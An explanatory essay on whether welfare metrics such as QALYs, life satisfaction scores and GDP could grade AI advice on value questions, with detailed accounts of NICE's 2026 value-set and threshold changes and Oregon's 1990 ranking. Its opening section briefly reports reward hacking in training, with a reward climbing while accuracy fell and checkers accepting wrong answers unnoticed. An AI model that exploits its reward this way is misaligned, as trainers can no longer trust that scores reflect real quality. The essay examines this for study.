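# Welfare metrics as checkers for value questions: QALYs, life satisfaction and GDP

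## What it means to check a value question with a score

A welfare metric is a number that stands for how well off people are. Three are widely used. Health economists use quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which multiply each year of life by a weight for health, with full health at 1 and being dead at 0. Survey researchers use life satisfaction scores, which people give by rating their life overall, usually from 0 to 10. National statistical offices use gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a period. Governments adopted these metrics for budgets and public statistics long before anyone trained an AI system to give advice. Whether they can also grade advice is a separate question. To use them this way, a person or a training program would estimate how a recommendation would affect QALYs, life satisfaction or GDP and treat the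 result as its grade.

Advice such as "fund this drug" or "take the job abroad" answers a value question. A value question is about what is better or what ought to be done, rather than what is or will be the case. AI systems already face such questions. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, includes scenarios in which a user wants guidance on an everyday dilemma, such as one about a friend who has prepared an unappealing meal.

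### A proof and a piece of advice

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. The proof, which he had worked on with Anthropic's model Claude, was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. Versions in ordinary prose exceeded 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*), so no mathematician could have read one overnight. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written programs had accepted the proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof could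 now be wrong only if all those programs had unnoticed bugs at once.

Programs like these are checkers. A checker takes a proposed answer and returns a score or a verdict without redoing the whole judgment. The ground truth is the correct answer, which one could use to test the checker's verdicts.

A program can establish that the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof prove a certain formal statement, but not that this statement is what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had to vet the wording. Nobody has a comparable statement for "this drug is worth funding". Before a program could check that sentence, someone would have to define "worth", and most of the dispute about the drug would then become a dispute about the definition.

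Logic can help a little with value questions. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) used a language model to extract 185 candidate dilemmas from four classical works and write each one as a premise and two duties in logical form. A solver then confirmed that in 156 of them, a person could fulfil either duty alone but not both. A program can therefore show that a dilemma is real, but the solver does not compute which duty should take priority.

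### Why training calls for a cheap score

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a procedure gives each answer a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a checker supplies the reward, for instance by comparing a final number with an answer key or by running code against tests.

The method uses millions of rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model this way on mathematics, coding and logic. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions and 16 answers to each, for a total of about 5.3 million graded answers. A person spending one minute on each answer would need about 44 working years to grade them all. The model's accuracy on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

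Human judgment is slow and inconsistent. The usual workaround is to collect comparisons between pairs of answers and train a second model, a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models need many comparisons and pick up annotators' biases and surface features such as length. DeepSeek replaced the human raters with a language model for its helpfulness comparisons. It queried the model four times per pair, averaged the judgments and discarded pairs without a clear winner. It then used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead the model to exploit the reward. Guo and colleagues name writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build.

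*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats checkers and human feedback as complements, with checkers for tasks such as mathematics and human feedback for subjective or context-dependent ones. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call the difficulty of checking answers to open-ended tasks a "verification gap". Rubrics, which list explicit criteria for marking an answer, are one attempt to fill it.

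The gap matters because AI improves at what can be checked. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and lists five properties that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. A welfare metric does not create the first of these, agreement on what a good solution is. It otherwise looks promising by Wei's standard, because it is a single number that ranks any set of options, and institutions with some authority already compute it.

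### No ground truth, or no cheap checker

People who say that value questions "can't be checked" may mean that no correct answer exists, or that one exists but nobody has a quick way to find it. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) distinguishes the ontological question of whether moral facts exist from the epistemological question of how anyone comes to know them. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) applies this distinction to AI. It argues that if there are no moral facts, a moral benchmark has nothing to measure a model against, and that even if there are, current benchmarks fail because the examples models meet in training differ from real-world situations.

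If there is no ground truth, a welfare score cannot be closer to or further from the right answer, but it can still express a standard that a community has chosen. A health service that funds drugs by their cost per QALY treats like cases alike, and a patient group that loses can see why. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) already uses moral data in this way. It takes its labels from ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios with set answers, and treats them as an "operational normative reference" without claiming that they are objective moral truth. This seems a fair reply to half of the 2022 argument, since one can benchmark against a convention. But such a benchmark only tests whether advice conforms to the convention, and someone still has to defend choosing that convention over another.

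If the ground truth exists but is hard to reach, the metric is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing we care about, and it can be wrong. Wei gives the example of a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which takes years to verify. The choice about the job abroad is even harder to verify, because the person lives only one of the two lives. If we knew the size and direction of a proxy's errors, we could correct them. But Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* that outside mathematics and code nobody measures the distance between the checker and the true objective, so a trainer cannot tell whether a rising reward reflects real improvement or an exploited flaw.

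These views differ on what a conflict between metrics means. Suppose QALYs favour one policy and GDP favours another. If both metrics are proxies for one truth about which policy is better, at least one of them is misleading, and it is worth finding out which. If both are conventions, neither is in error, and the community has to choose. Moral relativism is one intermediate position. It holds that the truth of a moral claim varies with social and cultural background, so a metric could be right in the country that built it and wrong in a neighbouring one. On any of these views, much of what goes into a welfare score is ordinary fact, and it helps to identify which parts are not.

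### Four steps from people's lives to a verdict

Every welfare metric reaches a verdict by the same route. Someone measures people's condition, puts a value on that condition, adds the values up across people and time, and applies a decision rule to the total. In symbols, if $h_{it}$ is the condition of person $i$ at time $t$, $v$ is the function that values it, and $a_{it}$ is the weight that this person and time receive in the sum, the score of an option is

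$$S = \sum_i \sum_t a_{it}\, v(h_{it})$$

The decision rule then uses the options' scores to choose among them, for example by picking the one with the highest $S$, or by accepting any option whose gain in $S$ is large enough for its cost.

| Step | QALYs | Life satisfaction | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Years lived, and answers to a health questionnaire | Answers to one survey question | Quantities of final goods and services |
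| Value | Weights from the public's stated preferences | The number the respondent gives | Market prices |
| Add up | A year at a given weight counts the same for anyone | A point counts the same for anyone | A dollar counts the same for anyone |
| Decide | Fund if the cost per QALY is low enough | Prefer more points for the money | Prefer higher output |

The table gives the simplest version of each metric. GDP fits the scheme loosely because it measures what an economy produces, which is only indirectly related to how well people are doing.

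Suppose a drug raises the health weight of 100 patients from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years, a gain of 0.2 × 10 × 100 = 200 QALYs. It costs £4 million, or £20,000 per QALY, and the health service funds anything below £25,000 per QALY, so it funds the drug. If the service decided that these patients' years should count for half, perhaps because the patients are very old, the cost per QALY would double to £40,000 and the service would not fund the drug, even though no fact about the drug had changed.

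The Happier Lives Institute's *The measurement of wellbeing* argues that comparisons of wellbeing involve more fact than people assume. The institute, a research group that recommends using life satisfaction scores to compare charities, likens them to asking which of two oddly shaped jars holds more water. That is a question of fact even if observers can only guess the answer, though calling the fuller jar better is a value judgment. Similarly, once people agree on what wellbeing is, whether curing an illness or relieving poverty adds more of it is a factual question. The institute considers it a moral judgment to decide what is good in itself and how to aggregate it.

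The argument holds, but it assumes agreement on most of what people dispute. Facts enter mainly at the measuring step, as survey answers, death rates, sales, and forecasts of how a policy would change them. Value judgments enter at all four steps. Measuring requires choosing what to record and about whom, and a health questionnaire, for example, leaves out a person's income. Valuing can draw on facts about what the public prefers, but no survey can establish that the public's preferences should count for more than patients' preferences. Adding up requires a view on whether it is worse for a two-year-old or a twenty-year-old to die, which the Happier Lives Institute lists as a question of value. A decision rule that picks the highest total leaves no room for a promise or a right that someone thinks should hold regardless of the total.

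### Three theories of what makes a life go well

The valuing step raises the question of what is good for a person, which philosophers usually answer in one of three ways. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. Preference theorists hold that it goes well when the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that goods such as health, knowledge and friendship benefit a person whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. The three views disagree about someone whose friends are all secretly pretending. If the deception never affects how the person feels, a hedonist thinks it doesn't make the life worse. A preference theorist thinks it does if the person wanted real friends, and an objective-list theorist thinks it does even if the person didn't care.

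Economists have moved between the families. Jeremy Bentham and others in the eighteenth century wanted public policy to maximise total happiness, and early economists assumed that they could measure happiness and compare it across people. In 1932 Lionel Robbins replied that economists need only assume stable preferences to predict behaviour, and don't need to measure wellbeing. His claim was about what economics requires, not what makes a life good, but it suited economists because they infer preferences from what people buy.

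GDP fits the preference theory best. Prices reflect what buyers will give up to have something, so total spending tracks the satisfaction of preferences, though only those of people who can pay. QALYs are closest to an objective list theory with health as its only item, because a year in good health counts in full whether or not the patient enjoys it. However, the weights come from the public's preferences. Life satisfaction is the hardest to match to a theory. The Happier Lives Institute uses it as a proxy for happiness, which fits hedonism, but survey respondents are evaluating their lives and may judge them by whether they achieved their ambitions. Deaton and Stone, whom the institute quotes, report that education is strongly correlated with evaluations of life but uncorrelated with ratings of feelings.

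### Four tests of a checker

How good a checker a welfare metric makes depends on its cost, its validity, its agreement with other checkers and its resistance to gaming.

The time it takes to check an answer by life satisfaction is easy to underestimate. A life satisfaction question takes about 30 seconds to answer, while a diary in which respondents reconstruct and rate the previous day takes some 40 minutes. This is a large part of why researchers have so much more data on satisfaction. But grading the answer "take the job abroad" requires knowing how satisfied the person would be after going and after staying, which a survey can't measure when the decision is made. Whoever is grading has to wait years or rely on a forecast.

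Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. Bathroom scales that give the same reading every time are reliable, but they are not a valid measure of height. When people answer a single life satisfaction question again between a day and two weeks later, their two answers correlate at 0.5 to 0.7, which is respectable for social science but far noisier than an answer key. To assess validity, the Happier Lives Institute looks at whether respondents find the question sensible, whether scores correlate with other signs of satisfaction (low scores predict suicidal thoughts, for example), and whether scores change as expected after events such as unemployment. It concedes that these checks all test whether the measure conforms to prior expectations. They can therefore expose a badly flawed measure, but they offer only weak evidence that a score should correct people's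 intuitions when the two conflict.

Agreement with other checkers is a partial substitute for ground truth. The Riemann proof gained credibility because programs written by different people in different programming languages all accepted it. Similarly, when welfare metrics rank two policies the same way, each metric becomes more credible, provided they don't share a source of error. Disagreement between welfare metrics is harder to interpret than disagreement between proof checkers, because the metrics may rest on different theories of wellbeing and so may not be checking the same thing.

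Resistance to gaming becomes urgent when a score is used in training, because a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). Automatic grading does not prevent this. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about tasks that programs can grade, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when this happens with an imperfect checker, and shows that trainers cannot in general detect the wrong answers the checker accepts from what they observe during training. It proposes auditing some of the answers for correctness and feeding the results back into training. An auditor can look up the solution to a mathematics problem, but would have to recognise good advice on drugs or careers without help from the score.

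## How a QALY is calculated and which value judgments enter it

Of the three metrics, QALYs come closest to working as a checker already. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which medicines to fund, and it relies heavily on each one's cost per QALY gained. Committees make the final decision after hearing from patients and doctors, but a medicine with a high cost per QALY starts at a serious disadvantage.

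Suppose a treatment brings the same improvement as the drug in the earlier example, from a health weight of 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years, without changing how long the patient lives. It costs £60,000 more per patient than current care. Each patient gains 2 QALYs, so each additional QALY costs £30,000. This arithmetic is simple, but producing the weights of 0.6 and 0.8 takes a questionnaire, more than a thousand interviews and a statistical model, and the people who design them have to make value judgments.

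### Five questions about health

Calculating the 0.6 starts with patients' answers to the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire from the EuroQol Group, an international research organisation. The questionnaire has one question each on mobility, self-care, usual activities (such as work or housework), pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, patients answer each question by choosing among five levels, from no problems to extreme problems. NICE prefers the EQ-5D for adults because people with any disease can fill it in, so a committee can compare a migraine drug with a cancer drug.

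The answers form one of 5⁵ = 3,125 possible five-digit profiles. *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026), from ISPOR, a professional society for health economists, gives 11111 as full health and 55555 as the worst state the questionnaire can describe. A patient with slight trouble walking, slight trouble working and moderate pain has the profile 21231.

A health benefit that the five questions don't cover counts only if it changes the answer to one of them. A treatment that restores someone's hearing adds no QALYs unless the patient also reports, say, fewer problems with usual activities or less anxiety. Whoever picks the questions therefore decides what counts as health when a committee divides the budget.

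Someone also has to decide whose health to record. If a man's illness wears out the daughter who looks after him, treating him may improve both their lives. But only 25, or 4%, of the technology appraisals (assessments of new medicines) that NICE published up to 2022 included carers' health, according to its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026).

### Trading years of life for health

Researchers turn a profile into a number by interviewing members of the public using a method called time trade-off. The interviewer describes a health state and offers a choice between living in it for ten years and living for *t* years in full health, each followed by death. The interviewer varies *t* until the respondent finds the two lives equally good. The value of the state is then *t*/10. Someone who considers six healthy years as good as ten years in the state gives it a value of 0.6.

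The time trade-off method puts quality and length of life on one scale, as a QALY requires, but it assumes that people's willingness to give up years measures how bad a health state is. A parent who wants to see a child grow up may refuse to give up any time. The interviewer then has to record the state as no worse than full health, even if the parent expects to be miserable in it.

Some respondents would rather die at once than spend ten years in a given state, so no value of *t* works. The interviewer then adds ten years of full health before the bad decade, and the respondent compares this twenty-year life with *x* years of full health alone. *Valuing health-related quality of life using a hybrid approach*, a Tunisian study, gives the value of the state as (*x* − 10)/10. Someone who would accept six healthy years is giving up four good years to avoid the bad decade, so the value is −0.4.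 Researchers had earlier tried adding healthy time for every state, including mild ones, but *Introducing the composite time trade-off* reports that the framing strongly affected the answers and that respondents found the task difficult. The composite method keeps the simple question for states better than death and adds the healthy decade only for the others.

The lowest possible value is −1, which a respondent reaches by giving up all ten healthy years. Anyone who thinks the state is even worse has no more years to give up. If the interviewer had offered twenty healthy years instead of ten, the lowest possible value would have been −2. This limit is therefore partly a design choice, and it matters most for treatments that bring people out of the worst states.

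### From 1,200 interviews to 3,125 values

A value set is a table that assigns a number to every health profile. *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L, a Generic Measure of Health-Related Quality of Life* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan for a new UK value set, and *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) reports the result. Between January and September 2023, interviewers spoke to 1,200 adults, 1,102 of them by video call. The sample matched the UK population on age, sex, ethnicity and socioeconomic group.

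The interview began with practice questions, including one about needing a wheelchair. Each person then valued ten health states, looked at the ranking their answers implied, and marked any answers they would reconsider, which the researchers excluded. The researchers also planned weekly checks on the interviewers. An interview counted as suspect if, for example, the respondent spent less than five minutes on the ten states in total, or valued 55555 at least 0.5 higher than their lowest-valued state. If 40% of an interviewer's interviews were suspect, the team would drop the interviewer's data and retrain them.

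The respondents valued only 102 of the 3,125 states. A statistical model supplied the other 3,023 by starting from 1 and subtracting an amount for each problem:

$$v = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{5} d_k(\ell_k)$$

Here $\ell_k$ is the level the patient reports on question $k$, and $d_k(\ell_k)$ is the estimated loss from that level, which is zero for "no problems". The result for 55555 is −0.567, so by this table a year in that state is worse than being dead.

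The formula subtracts the same amount for severe pain whether or not the person is also depressed. Critics had objected to this assumption in an earlier value set for England, and had also objected that its respondents valued only 86 states, about 3% of those possible. Rowen and colleagues answered that they knew of no evidence that such combinations need separate treatment, and that testing every combination would require an unmanageable number of states. They added 16 states to the earlier 86 because this improved the model's predictions.

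The model also averages over people who disagree. Losing the ability to walk may frighten a mountain guide far more than an accountant, but the table assigns the same loss to both.

### Whose preferences count

NICE requires values from a representative sample of the UK public. One argument for this is that the public pays for the NHS and anyone may come to need it, so everyone should have a say in how it ranks losses of health. The argument for asking patients is that they know what the condition is like. Researchers can run the same interview with them. In *Health State Utilities Associated With Treatment Burden in Cystic Fibrosis*, patients valued their own current health before they valued other states.

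People who have lived with a condition for years often consider it less bad than outsiders imagine. Using their values to calculate QALYs would therefore help patients in some ways and hurt them in others. Curing the condition would earn fewer QALYs, while keeping someone with the condition alive would earn more.

Health weights also depend on which country's value set is used. *Choice and impact of EQ-5D-5L value set in cost-utility analyses* scored patients' answers from two multinational trials with the value sets of different countries. In one trial, the estimated gain in health weight differed by an average of 0.013 between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring value sets. Different ways of filling in missing answers changed this estimate by only 0.004. A difference of 0.013 is small, but many treatments also produce small gains, and the cost per QALY is calculated by dividing by those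 gains.

### Multiplying by time and discounting

Analysts multiply each weight by the time the patient spends in that state. This assumes that the tenth year of pain is just as bad as the first. It also extends the interview results beyond the ten-year periods that respondents valued. Biz, Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, re-examined 39 NICE decisions and found that nearly all the models behind them covered between ten years and a lifetime, with the longest covering 80 years.

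Health economists usually then discount the future, which means counting a QALY next year as slightly less than a QALY this year. If $q_t$ is the health weight in year $t$, $T$ is the number of years and $r$ is the annual discount rate, then

$$\text{QALYs} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{q_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

NICE has long used an annual discount rate of 3.5% for both costs and health. In the example, the first year's gain of 0.2 counts in full, but the tenth year's gain counts as only 0.147. The ten years add up to 1.72 QALYs instead of 2. If the NHS pays the £60,000 at the start, the cost per QALY rises from £30,000 to about £34,900. At a rate of 1.5%, it would rise to about £32,000.

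One argument for discounting health is that costs are already discounted. If a health service discounted costs but not health, postponing a vaccination programme by a year would make it cheaper without reducing its benefit. The same would be true every year, so the service would never have a reason to start. Discounting both at the same rate avoids this problem, but choosing the rate is still partly a judgment about how much future patients matter compared with present ones. At 3.5%, a healthy year twenty years away counts for about half as much as one now. This puts prevention at a disadvantage, because its costs come early and its benefits late.

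### Adding up and dividing by cost

In the basic calculation, a QALY counts the same whoever gets it, so a banker's counts for no more than a cleaner's. Two QALYs could be ten years of reduced pain for one patient, one year of the same relief for ten patients, or two more years in full health for someone who would otherwise die. Treating QALYs equally is egalitarian in this sense, but it gives no priority to people who are worse off. NICE departs from equal weighting for severe conditions by multiplying the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7.

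Adding up QALYs across people also assumes that the distance between death and full health is the same for everyone, because each respondent's answers are measured on a scale between those two points. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) mentions recent critics who doubt that preferences stated in interviews can support such comparisons between people.

The cost per QALY compares the new treatment with current care:

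$$\text{cost per QALY} = \frac{C_{\text{new}} - C_{\text{current}}}{Q_{\text{new}} - Q_{\text{current}}}$$

$C$ is the cost of each option and $Q$ is the QALYs it brings. Because both differences depend on current care, the same drug can be good value where existing treatment is poor and bad value where existing treatment is good. NICE normally counts costs to the NHS and social services but not the wages a patient loses while ill. The manufacturer, which has a stake in the result, usually submits the calculation.

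The last step is to compare the figure with a threshold, the most the health service will normally pay for a QALY. Until April 2026, NICE's standard range was £20,000 to £30,000, so the undiscounted example fell at the top of that range.

### The same trials with a new value set

The UK replaced its value set in 2026, which made it possible to see how much the scores depend on the value set when the clinical evidence stays the same.

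NICE had been using values from interviews in the early 1990s. These were for an older questionnaire, the EQ-5D-3L, which had the same five questions but only three levels of answer, and so 243 possible profiles. In 2018, *Valuing health-related quality of life* presented a value set for England for the five-level version. In that set, 5.1% of health states were rated worse than death, compared with over a third in the old one. NICE declined to use it after independent reviewers criticised the data and the modelling, though its creators disputed some of the criticisms. For several years, therefore, patients filled in the five-level questionnaire and analysts converted their answers back to the old values.

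Biz and colleagues obtained the original models behind 39 decisions that NICE published between 2016 and August 2024. They replaced the health weights with estimates of what the new questionnaire and value set would have given, and kept every other input the same. The estimates came from a survey in which 50,000 people completed both versions of the questionnaire.

| Type of treatment | Decisions | Average change in QALYs gained | Average change in cost per QALY |
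|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +12.5% | −11.1% |
| Non-cancer, does not extend life | 11 | −37.5% | +61.4% |
| Non-cancer, extends life | 11 | Up in 7, down in 4 | Down in 7, up in 4 |

QALY gains rose in all 17 cancer decisions and fell in all 11 decisions about non-cancer treatments that don't extend life. Those 11 included treatments for migraine, psoriasis, ulcerative colitis and sleep apnoea.

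Both the increases and the decreases occur because the new weights are higher, especially for people in poor health, and closer together. Across all the states that each questionnaire can describe, the average value is 0.137 in the old set and 0.322 in the new one. Part of the difference comes from a penalty in the old set, which took an extra 0.269 off any state with an extreme problem on any question. The penalty applied to 211 of the 243 states, and a treatment that removed a patient's last extreme problem also removed the penalty, adding 0.269 to the measured gain.

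Suppose this changes the weights in the example from 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.7 and 0.825. A drug that keeps the untreated patient alive for another year now produces 0.7 QALYs instead of 0.6, but the treatment that improves the patient's health produces only 0.125 a year instead of 0.2. Over ten years, the treatment produces 1.25 QALYs, a fall of 37.5%, so at the same price of £60,000 it costs £48,000 per QALY.

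The new values can also change which of two treatments has the lower cost per QALY. If a skin treatment cost £30,000 per QALY under the old values and a cancer drug cost £33,000, the average changes that Biz and colleagues found would raise the skin treatment to about £48,400 and lower the cancer drug to about £29,300. A checker that selected the treatment with the lower cost per QALY would switch from the skin treatment to the cancer drug, even though neither patients' health nor the trial results had changed.

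The 39 decisions were not a random sample, and 11 is a small number for estimating an average. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size because the direction follows from the shape of the two value sets.

### New answers or new values?

The re-analysis cannot show that the British public now cares more about staying alive and less about feeling well, because the questionnaire changed along with the values. A patient whose pain is severe but not extreme had to choose between "some" and "extreme" on the old form but has an exact answer on the new one. Biz and colleagues predicted how patients would have filled in the new form and applied the new values to those predictions, so the 37.5% reflects both changes. The two sets of interviews also used different procedures for states worse than death, and the researchers fitted different statistical models.

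Cheng and colleagues took the answers that 7,169 people gave to the five-level version of the questionnaire in a 2017 health survey. They scored the same answers with both the 2018 England values and the new UK values. The averages were almost the same, at 0.885 with the England values and 0.891 with the UK values. But among people who described their general health as very bad, the averages were 0.313 and 0.243, mainly because the UK values subtract more for severe pain. A treatment that moved someone from that group's average to the average for people in good health would produce 0.61 QALYs a year with the England values and 0.69 with the UK values. Cheng and colleagues point out that these results don't show which value set is more accurate, since there is no external gold standard.

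Some of the shift probably reflects changed attitudes. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, notes that anxiety or depression and usual activities now carry relatively more weight, and mobility and self-care less. Pain still carries the most weight. It would not be surprising if people were more concerned about mental health than they were in the 1990s.

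OHE also notes that respondents in a time trade-off interview imagine their own lives, while other studies ask people how the health service should divide its resources. When those studies ask about end-of-life care, many people put better quality of life ahead of longer life. The new values push NICE's figures the other way, towards longer life. Both results can accurately reflect public opinion, since a person may want extra years for themselves and still think the NHS should spend its money on comfort. Someone has to decide which preference should guide the budget.

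### Why NICE adopted the new values

NICE switched to the new value set on 27 August 2026. In its consultation that spring, NICE argued that interviews from the early 1990s no longer reflect the population or its attitudes, that the five-level questionnaire picks up differences in health that the older one misses, and that interviewing and modelling methods have improved. An independent team also checked the new study's data and analysis throughout, which had not been done for the 2018 value set.

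These are good reasons to believe that the new table describes the public's preferences better. If those preferences determine what relief from psoriasis is worth, these reasons also show that it is worth less than NICE used to assume. But someone who thinks that suffering is bad regardless of how outsiders would trade it against years of life has no reason to accept the new figure as a correction.

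NICE acknowledged that people with some chronic and disabling conditions could lose out, but it expected little effect on access to medicines. *Impact of adopting the EQ-5D-5L value set* explains that the cost per QALY depends on the extra cost over current care, so a modest price cut can lower it a lot. Suppose the treatment in the example costs £200,000 over ten years and current care costs £140,000. After the switch to 1.25 QALYs, the manufacturer could bring the cost per QALY down from £48,000 to £35,000 by cutting its price by about 8%.

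NICE's expectation relies on confidential prices, so outsiders can't check it. Lamb (2026), writing for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, is less optimistic. The association reviewed 71 appraisals and found that patients could lose access to some medicines or face restrictions on them. Its members sell those medicines and would prefer not to cut prices, but in their reviews the association and NICE agree on which kinds of treatment gain and which lose.

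### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold turns a cost per QALY into a verdict. NICE (2025) announced that the government would raise the standard range to £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, and the change took effect in April 2026. NICE expected to recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year as a result. The example fares differently depending on which threshold and which earlier choices apply:

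| Version of the example | QALYs | Cost per QALY | Old range (£20,000–£30,000) | New range (£25,000–£35,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 2.00 | £30,000 | At the top | Inside |
| Discounting at 3.5% | 1.72 | £34,900 | Above | Just inside |
| 37.5% fewer QALYs, no discounting | 1.25 | £48,000 | Above | Above |
| 37.5% fewer QALYs, discounting at 3.5% | 1.08 | £55,800 | Above | Above |

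The government said the increase was meant to improve conditions for pharmaceutical companies in the UK, and it was part of a medicines deal with the United States. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026) report in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* that it followed US government threats of trade measures and warnings from drug companies that they might take investment elsewhere. Samantha Roberts, NICE's chief executive, defended the government's role, arguing that in a tax-funded health service it is right for government to decide how much to spend on health.

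Vallejo-Torres and colleagues object that the threshold leaves out what the NHS gives up. Money for a new medicine has to come from other services, such as cancer screening, mental health care or routine surgery, and the patients who would have benefited from them lose QALYs. Existing estimates suggest that the NHS produces one QALY for about every £13,000 of extra spending. If so, spending £60,000 on the example treatment gains 2 QALYs and loses about 4.6 elsewhere. At the top of the new range, other patients lose about 2.7 QALYs for each one gained.

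The editorial also cites an estimate that spending an extra £1 billion a year on new medicines in England would lead to about 4,500 more deaths and nearly 120,000 lost QALYs a year. That is £8,000 to £9,000 per QALY lost, well below £13,000, so the estimated harm depends a good deal on the method. But even if the true figure were £20,000, a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 would allow medicines that displace more health than they add.

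Supporters of the increase often cite inflation, since the old range had not changed for more than two decades. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues reply that the threshold should track how much health the NHS can produce with an extra pound, which need not follow prices. They add that NICE chose the old range by deliberation, before anyone had estimated this. The government also expects investment in the life sciences to benefit the wider economy, but Vallejo-Torres and colleagues consider that claim largely unsubstantiated.

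If the aim is to get the most health from a fixed budget, the right threshold is a factual matter that economists can try to estimate. A government may reasonably have other aims, such as jobs or good relations with a trading partner. But once it builds them into the threshold, a medicine can be judged "cost-effective" even though funding it reduces the population's total health, and nobody could tell this from the verdict alone.

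## Where ranking by QALYs collides with other moral judgments

In May 1990 the state of Oregon published a list of about 1,600 medical treatments ranked by cost per QALY, as a guide to what its public insurance for poor people should cover. No government had ranked nearly all of medicine this way before. The list put capping a tooth one place above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo grows outside the womb and can kill the woman. People hated the list, and the state soon dropped it. Their reaction alone doesn't show whether the ranking was wrong, because the people who rejected it could have been mistaken.

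### How a tooth came to outrank an operation

In 1987 Oregon's legislature stopped paying for most organ transplants under Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and moved the money to prenatal care. Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, needed a bone marrow transplant that Medicaid no longer covered, and he died that December. John Kitzhaber, a state senator and former emergency doctor, argued against simply restoring transplants, because thousands of poor Oregonians lacked even basic care (Perry and Hotze, 2011, *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services*). Under the plan that followed, Medicaid would cover everyone below the federal poverty line but pay for fewer treatments. A commission of eleven would rank the treatments, and the legislature would decide how far down the list to fund.

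The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research office of the US Congress, set out the method in its *Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (1992). Panels of clinicians estimated a patient's chances of being healthy, ill or dead five years later, with and without each treatment. In a telephone survey, 1,001 residents rated 29 symptoms and limitations from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 (good health). Combining the two gave an average gain in health weight, $NB$. With $C$ as the cost of the treatment and $D$ as the number of years the gain lasts, the commission calculated

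$$\text{cost per QALY} = \frac{C}{NB \times D}$$

and put the treatments with the lowest figures at the top. David Hadorn, a physician, published some of the results in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991):

| Rank | Treatment | Cost | Gain in health weight | Years | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 371 | Tooth cap | $38.10 | 0.08 | 4 | $117.60 |
| 372 | Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | $4,015 | 0.71 | 48 | $117.80 |
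| 376 | Splints for a jaw disorder | $98.51 | 0.16 | 5 | $122.20 |
| 377 | Removal of an inflamed appendix | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | $122.50 |

The last column is calculated from unrounded inputs. A tooth cap produces about 0.32 QALYs and the ectopic pregnancy operation about 34. The operation produces roughly 105 times as many QALYs but also costs 105 times as much, so the two treatments have about the same cost per QALY and rank next to each other.

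### Bad data or a bad principle?

David Eddy, a physician who specialised in cost-effectiveness, defended the method in 1991. According to Baker's (1999) lecture notes, Eddy argued that critics were comparing treating one tooth with treating one woman, when the real choice was between one operation and 105 capped teeth. He added that people would not need the analysis if they already knew what was important.

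That is a good defence of calculating, but the score for the tooth cap is still too high. It implies that someone would give up almost four months of healthy life to have a tooth capped. If 105 women had to choose between a tooth cap for each of them and surgery for whichever one turned out to have an ectopic pregnancy, few would accept a 1 in 105 chance of dying for the sake of a tooth. Each woman would be thinking only of herself, so a special duty to rescue others can't explain the choice.

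Part of the reason is that survey respondents rated symptoms without having to give anything up, whereas people in a time trade-off interview must say how many years of life they would give up for better health. In the resulting weights, being overweight or having facial acne took 0.215 off a person's health score, while losing consciousness from seizures, blackouts or coma took off only 0.114. OTA also found that clinicians had worked from longer symptom descriptions than interviewers read out over the telephone. OTA's own medical reviewers checked a sample of the clinicians' estimates and disagreed with most of them.

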